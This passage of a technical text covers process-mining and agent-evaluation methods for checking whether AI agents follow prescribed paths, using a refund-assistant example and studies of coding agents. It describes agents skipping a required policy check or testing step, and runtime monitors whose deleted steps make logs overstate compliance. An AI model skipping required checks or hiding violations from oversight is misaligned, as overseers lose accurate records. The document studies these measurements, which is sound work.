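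Rules in manuals often depend on the facts of the case. For example, an agent that orders a monitor from a supplier breaks the rules if the warehouse has that monitor in stock. The sequence of activities may be the same either way, so the log must include the result of the stock check.

Example runs are useful when nobody has written the rules down. Sharma, Mittal and Hu (2026), in *Learning Correct Behavior from Examples*, merge 2 to 10 runs marked as correct into one graph. They treat a step as essential if every route from the start to a successful end passes through it, and as optional otherwise. A new run passes if it contains the essential steps in order, even if it also contains other steps. After learning from three approved runs of a software test, the method correctly sorted 25 others into passes and failures. The evaluation was small and synthetic, and the product failures all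 came from one missing extension.

Approving another example can make required steps optional. Suppose a reviewer approves *abcdh* and *abfcdh*. Every route to the refund passes through the order lookup and the policy check, so both are essential. The search is optional, and *abdh* fails because it skips the policy check. Now the reviewer also approves *acbdh*, reasonably judging that the two lookups can happen in either sequence. If the method treats each lookup as the same state wherever it occurs, the merged graph gains a transition straight from the order lookup to the refund. One route now avoids the policy check and another avoids the order lookup, so both steps become optional and *abdh* passes.

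A model discovered from earlier runs is weaker still, because it shows what was usual and nobody has approved those runs. *Automata from Agent Traces* (Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues, 2026) builds such models from twelve public datasets of agent runs, including failed ones. Its method creates one state for each activity and one for the start. It permits a transition between two activities if the log contains that pair, but drops most pairs that occur only once. For the refund log, this gives a model with eight states that accepts all five variants, including the refunds without a policy check. The model also accepts *acdh*, a refund without an order lookup, although no run followed that path. The method joins the step from *a* to *c* in some runs to the step from *c* to *d* in others.

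More data would not solve the underlying problem. Cho and colleagues cite a 1967 result by E. Mark Gold, which implies that one cannot in general identify the rules behind a set of sequences from positive examples alone. A log contains only what happened, so a step that never appears in it may be forbidden or may just never have been useful.

Cho and colleagues found that a single model built from the runs of four language models on τ²-bench can completely replay the runs of each. They take this as evidence that the tools, tasks and prompts shape the paths more than the language model does. But the combined model contains transitions from all four, so it could fit each of them even if they chose very differently among the permitted steps. Even if the tools and prompts do narrow the paths, they may not determine each step, so the finding doesn't settle how much the language models direct themselves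 on this benchmark.

### Sequences and constraints

Once the analyst has a source, they need to put its content into a form that software can compare with a log. This can be a procedural model, which specifies the permitted sequences, or a declarative model, which specifies constraints. A declarative model permits whatever it doesn't explicitly forbid, as Wittlinger, Acitelli and colleagues (2026) explain in *Supporting Autonomous Process Execution within a Multi-Perspective Constraint Frame via Numeric Planning*.

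The documented refund path, written procedurally, is

a → b → c → (d or e) → h

A common notation for such models is the Petri net, in which a token moves through a series of places. An activity can run only if the place before it holds a token, and running it moves the token to the place after it. In *acbdh*, reading the request puts the token in the place before the order lookup. The second step is the policy check, which needs the token one place further on, so it can't run and the net rejects the trace there.

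The declarative version might consist of a single constraint, that *c* must precede *d*:

G(d → O c)

G means "at every point in the run" and O means "at this point or earlier", so the formula requires a policy check at some point before each refund. On its looser reading, the prompt's instruction to check the policy after every lookup becomes G(b → F c), where F means "at this point or later". Declare is one language for such constraints, and it also motivated the design of the rule language in *AgentLTL*.

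| Variant | Runs | Documented sequence | *c* must precede *d* | *c* must follow every *b* |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| abcdh | 50 | accepts | accepts | accepts |
| abceh | 20 | accepts | accepts | accepts |
| acbdh | 15 | rejects | accepts | rejects |
| abfcdh | 10 | rejects | accepts | accepts |
| abdh | 5 | rejects | rejects | rejects |
| Runs accepted | 100 in all | 70 | 95 | 80 |

The fifteen *acbdh* runs break the sequence but satisfy the first constraint, since the policy check still comes before the refund. The *abceh* runs satisfy it because they contain no refund, as would *ah*, in which the assistant reads the request and replies without doing anything else. A run of *acddh*, which pays the customer twice, would also satisfy it. The analyst can rule out *ah* and *acddh* with further constraints, such as at most one refund per run.

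The form in which an analyst records the path should match its source. If the prompt requires only that the check come before the refund, an analyst who records a fixed sequence will count permitted variations as disobedience. Constraints that are too tight can cause the same error. The benchmark in *AgentLTL* generates its constraints, including the order of the calls, from one correct run of each task, so it may penalise an order that would have worked just as well.

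Real systems often need both forms. Wittlinger and colleagues combine a Petri net for treating hip fractures with constraints on data and time. One constraint requires surgery within 36 hours of the assessment if the patient's temperature is no higher than 37 degrees. Violating any part of the model carries a penalty, and their planner looks for a continuation of the case that keeps the total penalty low. A sensible mixed model for the refund assistant might fix the first and last steps in code and constrain the steps in between.

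### Freedom within limits

Calvanese and colleagues, who are researchers in business process management, call this arrangement framed autonomy in their 2026 manifesto. The frame is the set of rules within which an agent chooses how to act. They distinguish normative frames, which set out what an agent must or must not do, from operational frames, which set out how to do the work.

Their example is an agent that must reject student assignments submitted after the deadline. An operational frame could require it to retrieve the student's name and ID, record them in a database and then send an email. A normative frame could replace all three instructions with one prohibition against deleting a rejected assignment without informing the student. The agent could then choose whether to send the email before or after updating the database, with much the same outcome for the student.

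The manifesto is a research agenda that lists how to elicit and specify frames among the unsolved problems. It also notes that software can enforce part of a frame, as when a purchasing system blocks payment for an order until a second person approves it. If the refund program withholds the refund tool until the policy check is complete, the code ensures that every log complies with "*c* must precede *d*". If the rule is only in the prompt, perfect compliance in the log means the model followed a rule it could have broken.

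Analysts should therefore count runs that break a limit separately from runs that choose freely within it. With "*c* must precede *d*" as the limit, 5 refund runs broke it, and 25 stayed within it but departed from the documented path. Reporting these together as 30 deviations would mix refunds that may need investigating with ones that took another permitted route. Neither count shows what determined the steps. An agent can direct nearly all of its own work without breaking a limit, while an otherwise scripted system can break one through a single choice that its developers left to a model.

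## Comparing the runs with the prescribed path

Seventy of the 100 refund runs follow the documented path, but that count doesn't show how far the other thirty depart from it, or at which step. Conformance checking can show both. *A Task Taxonomy for Conformance Checking* (2025) divides the main techniques into rule checking (for example, confirming that a policy check precedes every refund), token replay and alignments. The last two compare a trace with a model of the permitted sequences and give it a fitness score from 0 to 1.

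### Replaying a run with tokens

Rozinat and van der Aalst described token replay in *Conformance Checking of Processes Based on Monitoring Real Behavior* (2008). The replay begins with one token in the first place of a Petri net and runs the recorded activities in order. Each activity consumes one token and produces another. If the place before an activity is empty, the procedure creates the missing token and continues, so one deviation doesn't stop the replay. At the end, it consumes the token in the last place and counts any tokens left elsewhere.

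This is the replay of *acbdh*, in which the assistant checks the policy (*c*) before it looks up the order (*b*). The counts are running totals.

| Step | What happens | Produced | Consumed | Missing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| start | a token appears in the first place | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| *a* | runs normally | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| *c* | finds no token, so the procedure creates one | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| *b* | runs normally | 4 | 3 | 1 |
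| *d* | runs normally | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| *h* | runs normally | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| end | the procedure consumes the last token | 6 | 6 | 1 |

One token remains in the place before the policy check, because the order lookup put it there after the check had already run. The fitness formula is

fitness = ½ (1 − m/c) + ½ (1 − r/p)

where m, c, r and p are the numbers of missing, consumed, remaining and produced tokens. For *acbdh* this gives 1 − 1/6, or 0.833. The run with no policy check, *abdh*, also has one missing and one remaining token, but only five consumed and five produced, so its fitness is 0.80. Adding up the tokens across all 100 runs gives a fitness of 0.966 for the log.

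The ten runs with a search, *abfcdh*, have a perfect score because the search is removed before scoring. Rozinat and van der Aalst assume that the analyst first removes any event with no counterpart in the process model, and the documented path contains no search. This is reasonable when the extra events are status messages, but when measuring self-direction it could remove the steps that an AI system added on its own initiative.

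Token counts also help locate a deviation. In an insurance example, Rozinat and van der Aalst replay 1,459 claims, 51 of which skip a required consultation with an expert. Fitness is still 0.995, but 51 tokens remain in the place before the consultation and 51 are missing from the place after it. Rozinat and van der Aalst suggest that the model may lack an option to skip the consultation. A mismatch can mean the process went wrong or the reference model is wrong, and someone who knows the work has to decide which.

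Leftover tokens can also make the score too high, because they permit activities that the model would otherwise rule out. Suppose the assistant in *acbdh* checks the policy a second time after paying the refund, which gives *acbdch*. The leftover token permits the second check, so no further token is missing. Consumed and produced tokens both rise to seven, and fitness rises from 0.833 to 0.857 even though the run is now further from the documented path.

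### Finding the cheapest match

*Conformance checking using cost-based fitness analysis* (Adriansyah, van Dongen and van der Aalst, 2011) helped turn the comparison into an optimisation problem, in which the aim is to find the permitted path with the smallest total penalty for differences from the trace. *Replaying History on Process Models for Conformance Checking and Performance Analysis* (van der Aalst, Adriansyah and van Dongen, 2012) explains the approach more fully.

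An alignment pairs the trace with one complete path through the model, step by step. In a synchronous move, both advance by the same activity. In a log move, only the trace advances, because it contains an event that the model doesn't allow at that point. In a model move, only the path advances, because it requires an activity that the trace lacks. The standard penalty is 0 for a synchronous move and 1 for a log or model move. The penalty for pairing two different activities is so high that the best alignment never includes such a pair.

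One alignment of *acbdh* with the documented path is

| Trace | a | c | b | – | d | h |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Model** | a | – | b | c | d | h |

One alignment has a log move on the first *c* and a model move on the second, so it costs 2. Another keeps the policy check in place and moves the order lookup instead, and also costs 2. In the first alignment, the assistant checked the policy too early, while in the second it looked up the order too late. Because the costs are equal, software that reports only one best alignment will choose between them arbitrarily.

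Finding the best alignment is like finding the shortest route on a map. Each point pairs a position in the trace with a state of the model, and each move to another point adds a known penalty. The best alignment is the route with the lowest total penalty from the start of both to the end of both. Existing tools adapt A*, a standard algorithm for shortest paths.

The search can be slow. Berti and van der Aalst (2020), in *A Novel Token-Based Replay Technique to Speed Up Conformance Checking*, write that analysts had abandoned token replay for methods such as alignments, even though these scale poorly, and propose a faster form of replay. *Computational Complexity of Alignments* (2026) still describes alignments as the state of the art. The computation is trivial for the refund log, but agents can take hundreds of steps in a run. A team that wants to check every run as it finishes may have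 to use token replay, even though it is rougher.

The fitness of a single trace is

fitness = 1 − cost / (length of the trace + length of the shortest path through the model)

The denominator is the cost of the worst case, in which nothing matches, so the alignment has a log move for every event and a model move for every step of the shortest path. The refund assistant's shortest path has five steps.

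| Variant | Runs | Moves that cost something | Cost | Fitness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| abcdh | 50 | none | 0 | 1 |
| abceh | 20 | none | 0 | 1 |
| acbdh | 15 | one log move and one model move | 2 | 1 − 2/10 = 0.80 |
| abfcdh | 10 | log move on the search | 1 | 1 − 1/11 = 0.909 |
| abdh | 5 | model move on the policy check | 1 | 1 − 1/9 = 0.889 |

The average fitness, weighted by the number of runs, is 0.955. The searches now lower the score, and so does the second policy check in *acbdch*. That run's best alignment has a cost of 3, so its fitness is 0.727, lower than the 0.80 for *acbdh*.

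### What the average hides

Fitness can be high even when many runs deviate, because a deviating run can still match most of the path. Here fitness is 0.955, although 30 of the 100 runs deviate. If the assistant only read the request and replied, the run *ah* would still have a fitness of 1 − 3/7, or 0.571. Van der Aalst and colleagues give a more extreme example, a log of 1,391 reimbursement requests and a model that permits only one sequence. Only 455 of the requests follow that sequence, but fitness is 0.8 because every request contains several of the expected steps.

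The average also doesn't show which deviations matter. The five refunds without a policy check have a fitness of 0.889, and the fifteen runs that checked the policy before looking up the order have 0.80. An auditor would rank the fifteen runs higher, because they still checked the policy before paying. They score lower because a step done out of order counts as two moves, a log move and a model move, while a skipped step counts as one.

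An analyst can correct the ranking by changing the costs. Van der Aalst and colleagues note that skipping a payment may deserve a much higher cost than skipping a minor check. Suppose a missing policy check costs 5 and every other log or model move still costs 1. The shortest path through the model then costs 9 instead of 5, and the formula uses costs in place of lengths. The fitness of *abdh* falls to 1 − 5/13, or 0.615, while that of *acbdh* rises to 1 − 2/14, or 0.857. The new costs also determine the best alignment of *acbdh*, because moving the order lookup now costs much less than moving the policy check. The average over all 100 runs hardly changes, at 0.953, because only five of them skip the policy check.

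The number 5 in this example is arbitrary. *History-based construction of log-process alignments for conformance checking* warns that costs set by human judgement are error-prone and can lead to alignments that are not the most probable explanation of what went wrong. It proposes calculating the costs from past runs instead. This could help an analyst reconstruct what probably happened, but past runs are a poor guide to how serious a deviation is. If an agent has skipped a check a hundred times, the next skip is just as serious, even though it is easy to explain.

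It is therefore better to report fitness by variant, with the moves behind each score. At unit costs, the refund log contains 25 log moves and 20 model moves. Each of the fifteen reorderings produces one log move and one model move. The remaining log moves are ten searches, and the remaining model moves are five missing policy checks. The analyst can look up these steps in the detailed records, which may contain evidence of whether code, a person or a model selected them.

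### Precision and the model that allows everything

Fitness always reaches 1 if the reference model is permissive enough. A bare agent loop, used as the reference for the refund assistant, allows all seven activities at every step, so it can reproduce all five variants without deviation. It could also reproduce a run that repeatedly refunds the customer before reading the request. Rozinat and van der Aalst call such a reference a "flower" model, and they introduced further measures because fitness alone cannot rule it out.

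Precision measures how much a reference allows beyond what the log contains. For each event, the analyst takes the steps that came before it in that run and counts two things. One is how many different activities the log shows after exactly those steps, and the other is how many the model allows there. Precision is the average ratio:

precision = (1/|E|) × Σ |en_L(e)| / |en_M(e)|

Here E is the set of all events in the log, en_L(e) is the set of activities that the log records at the point where event e occurred, and en_M(e) is the set that the model allows there. Researchers call the allowed steps that no run took "escaping edges" or "escaping arcs", because they lead out of the recorded behaviour. A model with more of them has lower precision.

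For the agent loop, en_M(e) always contains seven activities. The other set depends on the steps so far.

| Steps so far | Events at this point | Different next activities | Product |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| none | 100 | 1 (*a*) | 100 |
| *a* | 100 | 2 (*b*, *c*) | 200 |
| *ab* | 85 | 3 (*c*, *d*, *f*) | 255 |
| *abc* | 70 | 2 (*d*, *e*) | 140 |
| every other beginning | 150 | 1 | 150 |
| Total | 505 | | 845 |

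Precision is 845 / (505 × 7), or 0.24. This calculation counts only positions followed by an event, so it leaves out the option of stopping.

When a log doesn't fit the model perfectly, van der Aalst and colleagues replace each trace with its best-matching path before calculating precision. With the documented path as the reference, all 100 refund runs become *abcdh* or *abceh*. Together, these use every option the path offers, so precision is 1. The same runs can therefore have very different scores, depending on the reference.

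| Reference | Fitness | Precision |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Documented path | 0.955 | 1 |
| Agent loop that allows any activity at any step | 1 | 0.24 |
| List of the five recorded variants | 1 | 1 |

Perfect fitness to the loop doesn't show whether the assistant is scripted, because every log would score 1. A program that always runs *abcdh* would have the same fitness as a model that chose every step freely. Low precision doesn't show that the assistant is choosing freely either, because the fixed program's precision would be even lower than the refund log's 0.24. It would use only one of the seven allowed activities at each step, for a precision of 1/7, or about 0.14.

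The list of five variants, by contrast, has perfect scores because an analyst copied it from the log. Van der Aalst and colleagues test a similar list of all 21 sequences in their reimbursement log. They also measure generalisation, which estimates how likely a new run is to fit the model. It was 0.99 for the list, because most runs belonged to a few common sequences. When they assumed that each sequence had occurred only once, it fell to about 0.12. By the same formula, the list of refund variants has a generalisation of 0.996. Generalisation therefore reveals a copied list only if runs rarely repeat, as may happen with an agent that does long and varied tasks.

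Even reference models discovered from the same log can differ greatly in precision. In *Automated Event Log Generation from Unstructured Text Using Finetuned LLMs* (2026), two discovery algorithms produced models from a log of road traffic fines. The Inductive Miner's model had perfect fitness and a precision of 0.40, while the Heuristics Miner's had high fitness and a precision of 0.90.

Many published fitness scores measure the quality of the process model rather than the behaviour of the system that produced the log. In *M2-PALE*, Qian, Zhao and Miller (2026) had a checkers program play 100 games for each colour and discovered process models from its moves. They then used fitness to judge how well the discovery algorithms had captured those moves. A low score would indicate a fault in the process model, since nobody had prescribed the moves.

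Precision would be more useful for measuring self-direction if the log contained the real options at each step. Beyel and van der Aalst call event logs "translucent" if they record which activities were available as well as which one ran, and they have shown how to include this information in precision. If the refund program offered only the policy check after an order lookup, a translucent log would show one option at that step instead of seven. Saving an agent's tool list with each call to the model would produce a close approximation of such a log.

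### Scores in agent toolkits

Developers who test agents mostly use simpler scores. Google Cloud's *Evaluate Gen AI agents* defines several that compare the list of tool calls an agent makes with a reference list for the same task. It calls such a list a trajectory. Exact match is 1 if the two lists are identical and 0 otherwise. In-order match is 1 if the run contains every call in the reference in the same order, even with other calls in between. Any-order match is the same but ignores order. Trajectory precision is the share of the run's calls that appear in the reference, and trajectory recall is the share of the reference's calls that appear in the run.

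Trajectory precision is unrelated to process-model precision, which depends on what the model would have allowed. In the following table, the reference is *abcdh* and each activity counts as a tool call.

| Run | Exact | In-order | Any-order | Trajectory precision | Trajectory recall | Alignment fitness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| abfcdh | 0 | 1 | 1 | 5/6 = 0.83 | 1 | 0.909 |
| acbdh | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.80 |
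| abdh | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 4/5 = 0.80 | 0.889 |

The run that issued a refund without a policy check has perfect trajectory precision, because all its steps belong to the reference. The run with an extra search has perfect recall. The reordered run has perfect precision and recall, since neither depends on order. A run that paid the customer twice, *abcddh*, would score 1 on every trajectory metric except exact match. Its alignment fitness would be 0.909, the same as that of the run with the harmless extra search.

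Google's Agent Development Kit (ADK) offers the same three kinds of match. Exact match is the default, and ADK's *Evaluation Criteria* recommends it where any deviation counts as a failure. In-order match is for cases where certain key calls must happen in sequence, and any-order match is for cases where order doesn't matter, such as a set of five searches. ADK scores each exchange with the agent 1 or 0 and averages the scores. If the reference for each refund case ended with the correct decision, the hundred runs would average 0.70 on exact match, 0.80 on in-order match and 0.95 on any-order match, so a report of the average needs to include the kind of match used.

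Exact match in ADK also compares the arguments of each call, so a run that looked up the wrong order would fail even if it took every step in the prescribed sequence. This makes sense for testing whether the agent works, and ADK lists regression testing, which checks that an update hasn't changed established behaviour, among the main uses. An analyst measuring self-direction, though, should compare only the activity names, because an argument is part of what happens inside a step.

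These scores need a reference for every task, so they suit a fixed test set better than live use. They are easy to explain and compute, and they can be more informative than fitness when a single step is critical. One of Google Cloud's scores checks only whether a particular tool appears in a run. If it were set to look for the policy check, it would pick out exactly the five *abdh* runs.

### Coding agents and the plan in their prompt

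The largest body of evidence on whether agents follow a prescribed path comes from programming. *Process-Centric Analysis of Agentic Software Systems* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analysed 4,000 attempts to fix real bugs. Two coding agents, SWE-agent and OpenHands, each ran with four language models on the 500 tasks in the SWE-bench Verified benchmark. The models were DeepSeek-V3 (released in December 2024), DeepSeek-R1 (January 2025), and Devstral Small and Claude Sonnet 4 (both May 2025). All four are now old, so the results are better evidence about the method than about current agents.

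The study turns each run into a graph called a Graphectory. Each distinct action, such as viewing a certain file, becomes one node, and repeating the action leads back to the same node. If an agent bundles several commands into one step, the method separates them. Temporal edges connect actions in the order they ran. Structural edges connect a directory to the files inside it, or a file to a block of its code, so the graph also shows how the agent moved around the project.

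Each node also gets a phase label: localisation (finding the bug), patching (editing the code), validation (testing the fix) or general. Writing each phase as a letter, with a subscript for repeats, gives a summary such as L₅P₅LPV, which means five localisation actions, five patching actions, then one each of localisation, patching and validation. In the same notation, the prompt's plan is L, P, V. A run complies if it goes through the phases in that order, even if it returns to earlier ones.

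On one Django bug, SWE-agent with Devstral took the path L₅P₅LPV, which complied with the prescribed path. With DeepSeek-V3, it took L₆P, which violated the prescribed path because the agent submitted its patch without testing it. Both patches fixed the bug. Across the study, most runs of every agent and model began with localisation. Successful runs nearly always ended in validation, whereas unsuccessful ones often stopped during localisation or patching.

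The naming rules limit which violations the study could find. Running a test counts as localisation before the first edit and as validation afterwards, so by definition no run can validate before it patches. The prompts also ask the agent to reproduce the bug before fixing it, but the study treats this as part of localisation, so an agent that never reproduced the bug could still count as following the prescribed path.

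The graphs varied a great deal in complexity. *Graphectory Viewer* (Jyu, Liu and Jabbarvand, 2026) gives averages for the 3,973 non-empty runs.

| Model | Distinct actions per run, SWE-agent | Distinct actions per run, OpenHands |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 12.6 | 19.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 15.0 | 26.0 |
| Devstral Small | 23.5 | 72.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 46.5 | 59.9 |

Claude Sonnet 4, the strongest of the four, explored more of the project and ran more tests than the DeepSeek models. Every model took more distinct actions in OpenHands. Liu and colleagues think this is probably because its prompt is more detailed, but the two agents' different tools and limits may also contribute. SWE-agent had a budget of two dollars per task, while OpenHands could continue for up to 100 iterations. Devstral's jump probably also came from its training, which used OpenHands.

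Complexity also rose with difficulty, which the benchmark measures by how long a person would need to fix the bug. The trend was statistically significant for most combinations of agent and model. For example, SWE-agent with DeepSeek-V3 fixed an easy bug in 10 steps and a medium one in 15.

The complexity of a run still doesn't measure how much the agent directed itself. A detailed prompt that tells an agent to install the software, run the tests and write a script will add actions that the model didn't choose. Failure can also lengthen a run. One agent tried and failed to edit the same file 183 times, until it ran out of budget.

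Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026), in *From Plan to Action*, followed up with 21,120 runs of SWE-agent and a score for partial compliance. They replaced Claude Sonnet 4 with GPT-5 mini, from August 2025, and made reproducing the bug a phase of its own. The score combines three numbers. Coverage is the share of the plan's phases that appear in the run. Order is the share that appear in the right relative order, judged by when each first occurs. Fidelity is the number of phases in the plan divided by the number of different phases in the plan and the run together, so it falls when the run contains something extra. The overall score is

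plan compliance = (coverage × order × fidelity)^(1/3)

If each step of *abcdh* counts as a phase, the run without a policy check has coverage 0.8, order 0.8 and fidelity 1, for a score of 0.86. The reordered run scores 0.93 and the run with a search scores 0.94. Unlike alignment fitness at unit costs, this score ranks the run without a policy check lowest, because an omission lowers both coverage and order.

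The models departed from the plan in different ways. DeepSeek-V3 rarely acted outside the plan, with a fidelity of 0.99, but it often skipped phases or took them out of order. Devstral kept to the order but added phases of its own. GPT-5 mini usually skipped reproducing the bug, and DeepSeek-R1 complied least. Runs that fixed the bug tended to comply more. However, agents given no plan also followed parts of it, so a run may comply for reasons other than the prompt. On SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark, compliance was 13% lower on average.

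The way actions are labelled affects this result too. An agent that edits the code before writing a test to reproduce the bug has done two phases in the wrong order. But the method counts any new test after an edit as validation, so it records the reproduction phase as missing. Two of the researchers labelled 320 actions by hand and agreed almost perfectly with the software, which shows that the rules are easy to apply consistently but doesn't remove this effect.

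A high compliance score can also come from software that corrects the agent during the run. In the Graphectory study, Liu and colleagues added a monitor to SWE-agent and tried it on 86 cases in which a model had repeatedly run into trouble. When a step broke the plan, the monitor deleted that step from the run and sent the agent a message explaining what to do instead. The share of runs with violations fell from 74% to 17% with DeepSeek-V3, 53% to 18% with DeepSeek-R1, and 37% to 9% with Devstral. *Online Monitoring and Corrective Steering of Programming Agents* (2026) describes a related system, LivePlan, and also finds that many violations during its runs don't appear in the final trajectories. Unless the log keeps the deleted steps, an analyst will credit the model with compliance that the monitor enforced.

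## Measuring variation when there is no prescribed path

If an agent's program lets the model call any tool at any time, and its prompt gives only a goal, conformance checking has nothing useful to compare the runs with. An analyst can still measure how much the runs differ from one another. These measurements are easy to compute and locate the points where runs diverge. Although runs of a simple script look alike, variation between runs is a poor measure of self-direction because it is weak evidence about what determined the steps.

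### Counting which step follows which

Process discovery often starts with a directly-follows graph, which van der Aalst's *Foundations of Process Discovery* describes as the baseline method in most commercial process-mining tools. Each activity is a node, and an arrow from one activity to another is labeled with the number of times the second immediately followed the first in the same run. These are the counts from the refund log.

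| Activity | What came next | Total |
| --- | --- | --- |
| *a*, read the request | *b* 85, *c* 15 | 100 |
| *b*, look up the order | *c* 70, *d* 20, *f* 10 | 100 |
| *c*, check the policy | *d* 60, *e* 20, *b* 15 | 95 |
| *d*, refund | *h* 80 | 80 |
| *e*, refuse | *h* 20 | 20 |
| *f*, search | *c* 10 | 10 |

That makes 405 transitions. An artificial start node before *a* and an end node after *h* complete the graph.

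Any activity with more than one outgoing arrow is a branch, so the log has three branches, after *a*, *b* and *c*. The documented path includes only one choice, between refund and refusal after the policy check. A branch that is in the specification is a decision point, and one that appears only in the runs is a variation point. The branches after *a* and *b* are variation points. The branch after *c* is a decision point with an undocumented third exit, back to the order lookup.

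Loops are harder to interpret. The arrows from *b* to *c* and from *c* to *b* form a loop because some runs did *b* first and others did *c* first, although no run in the log did either step twice. *A practitioner's guide to process mining* (van der Aalst, 2019) gives a larger example, a simulation of 10,000 cases of a small process with seven activities, in which three strands of work ran in parallel. The cases fell into 1,159 variants, and the graph was almost fully connected, with loops between activities that ran at most once per case. An analyst who sees a loop should therefore check individual runs before concluding that an agent repeated itself.

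Tools usually let the analyst hide rare arrows to make the graph readable, but this can also mislead. If we keep only arrows with a count of at least 20, the refund graph still shows 20 runs going straight from the order lookup to a refund. Fifteen of those runs had already checked the policy, but the filter has removed the arrow from *a* to *c* that shows this. *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents* (2026) draws a similar graph of agents' tool calls and hides transitions below 5% or 7.5%, depending on their kind. Filtering is reasonable for a picture, but measures of variation should use the unfiltered counts, because removing rare transitions makes the runs look more alike than they were.

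### Variant entropy and next-step entropy

Entropy expresses how unpredictable a choice is, in bits. If option i has share pᵢ of the total, then

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Entropy is 0 when the same option always occurs and 1 when two options are equally common. In *Entropy as a Measure of Log Variability*, Back, Debois and Slaats (2019) explored using it to decide whether a flow diagram or a set of constraints would suit a log better.

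Variant entropy applies the formula to the shares of the variants, as *Towards Quantifying Privacy in Process Mining* (2020) does. For the refund log this is

0.5 × 1.00 + 0.2 × 2.32 + 0.15 × 2.74 + 0.1 × 3.32 + 0.05 × 4.32 = 1.92 bits

If all 100 runs had been different, the entropy would have been log₂ 100, or 6.64. Reports should include the formula with any entropy figure because the names of these measures are not standardized. *An Experimental Comparison of Alternative Techniques for Event-Log Augmentation* (2025) uses "trace entropy" for a measure of how diverse the traces are, while *Mind the Gap* (2025) uses "variant-entropy" for a measure based on the beginnings that traces share.

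Next-step entropy applies the same formula to each row of the directly-follows table. It is 0.61 bits after *a*, 1.16 after *b* and 1.31 after *c*. It is 0 after *d*, *e* and *f*, which each had only one successor. The average over all 405 transitions is

(100 × 0.61 + 100 × 1.16 + 95 × 1.31) / 405 = 0.74 bits

This measure takes account only of the last step, so it makes the runs look less predictable than they are. After an order lookup the assistant seems to have three options. But in the fifteen runs where it had already checked the policy, it always went on to the refund. If we take account of every earlier step in the run, uncertainty remains at only three points: 0.61 bits after *a*, 0.83 after *ab* (which 85% of runs reach) and 0.86 after *abc* (70%). Weighted by those shares, they add up to the variant entropy:

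0.61 + 0.85 × 0.83 + 0.70 × 0.86 = 1.92 bits

The three points contribute about equally to the log's variety. Averaged over 405 transitions, the uncertainty is 0.47 bits per step instead of 0.74.

Runs that took the same steps can still differ in what the agent has seen. For example, two runs may both have just looked up an order but found very different orders. *GraphACM* (2026) therefore merges equivalent states from repeated runs of one task and compares the actions the agent took from each state. This is a better basis for studying choices than comparing runs by their steps alone.

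Action entropy is a cruder measure that ignores order. It depends only on each activity's share of all events, and is 2.56 bits for the refund log. A script that always ran *abcdh* would score 2.32, because its five activities are equally common. Swapping the two lookups in the fifteen *acbdh* runs would not change the score. *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence* (2026) makes a similar distinction between measures of consistency. One compares only the sets of action types in two runs, ignoring order and repetition, while another is sensitive to both order and length.

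### Entropy computed from agents' traces

*Entropy-Based Observability for AI Agent Behavior* (Arigbabu, 2026) proposes measures of this kind for monitoring agents and calls the diversity of complete paths "trajectory entropy". The first test used 72 synthetic runs, with four agent designs each running six tasks three times.

| Design | Average steps | Action entropy | Trajectory entropy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
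| Direct answer from a model | 2.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Model with search | 3.22 | 1.78 | 1.53 |
| Planner and executor | 4.89 | 2.80 | 1.80 |
| Model with search and code | 4.11 | 2.25 | 1.89 |

The planner has the highest action entropy but not the highest trajectory entropy, so the two measures can rank the same systems differently. The direct design has an action entropy of 1 bit only because it has two kinds of step, even though it always takes them in the same order.

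The traces were synthetic, with patterns known in advance, so this tested the formulas, not how models behave. Each figure also pools six tasks. An agent that followed one fixed path per task, with a different path for each task, would have a trajectory entropy of log₂ 6, or 2.58 bits, so differences between tasks alone could produce values of about this size.

The second test used real models. An agent that plans courses of study handled the same three requests in LangChain, using an OpenAI model, and in Google's Agent Development Kit, using Gemini 2.5 Flash. Both versions had an action entropy of 2.322 bits (log₂ 5) and a trajectory entropy of 0, because the study converted every run to the same five-step planning trace (assess the learner, select modules, build a weekly schedule, design assessments, respond). Any system whose runs went through that conversion would get the same scores.

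Arigbabu acknowledges that the match isn't evidence of identical behaviour. The study had only six runs and never repeated a request in the same framework, so it could not have shown how consistent either version was. It shows that one program can compute these figures for agents built in different frameworks, and that a shared format can erase the differences an analyst is looking for.

A format with only a few kinds of step can preserve more if it records them in the order the agent took them. Deng (2026), in *Your Agent Has a Genome*, writes each run as a string of four letters: X for exploring, E for executing (changing something), P for planning and V for verifying. An agent that reads a directory, reads a file, writes a fix and runs the tests produces XXEV. Deng encoded 347 runs from DunCrew, an agent system in everyday use, over eight days when it ran on a single Qwen model. After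 an executing step, the agent executed again 68.0% of the time, explored 20.1%, planned 9.8% and verified 2.1%. The entropy of those shares is 1.29 bits out of a possible 2, and the entropy for each of the other three letters is between 1.42 and 1.59 bits, so the next kind of step was fairly hard to predict from the last one.

Some of that variety came from outside the model. For 246 of the 347 runs, DunCrew had a monitor that sent the model corrective messages, and its rules fired in 193 of those runs. One rule triggered an instruction to stop and change direction after twelve exploring steps in a row. If the model followed it, the coded rule and the written instruction had at least influenced the next step, but the pooled transition table doesn't distinguish that step from any other.

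Deng also encoded 2,000 public runs of SWE-agent with three sizes of Llama model. These strings contain no P because SWE-agent, the software surrounding the model, requires a command on every turn. Successful runs went from editing to verifying 54.2% of the time and unsuccessful ones 28.1%. The encoding counts submitting the finished patch as verification, so a run could be counted as verifying without testing anything. The gap may therefore not reflect a difference in how the models worked.

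Some of Deng's figures are inconsistent. A later passage puts the two rates at 28.1% and 13.5%. The DunCrew runs are said to average 8.7 steps, although the two groups that make up the dataset average 22.2 and 14.0. The study is more useful as a demonstration of the encoding than as a source of reliable rates.

### How much of the variation belongs to the model

To find out whether a model has characteristic habits, one has to observe it on several tasks and in several harnesses, a harness being the software that runs the model and its tools. Zhao, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents*, collected 345,667 public runs and analysed 27,803 of them, covering 80 models, 12 kinds of task and 50 harnesses. For each feature of a run, such as its next-step entropy, they fitted

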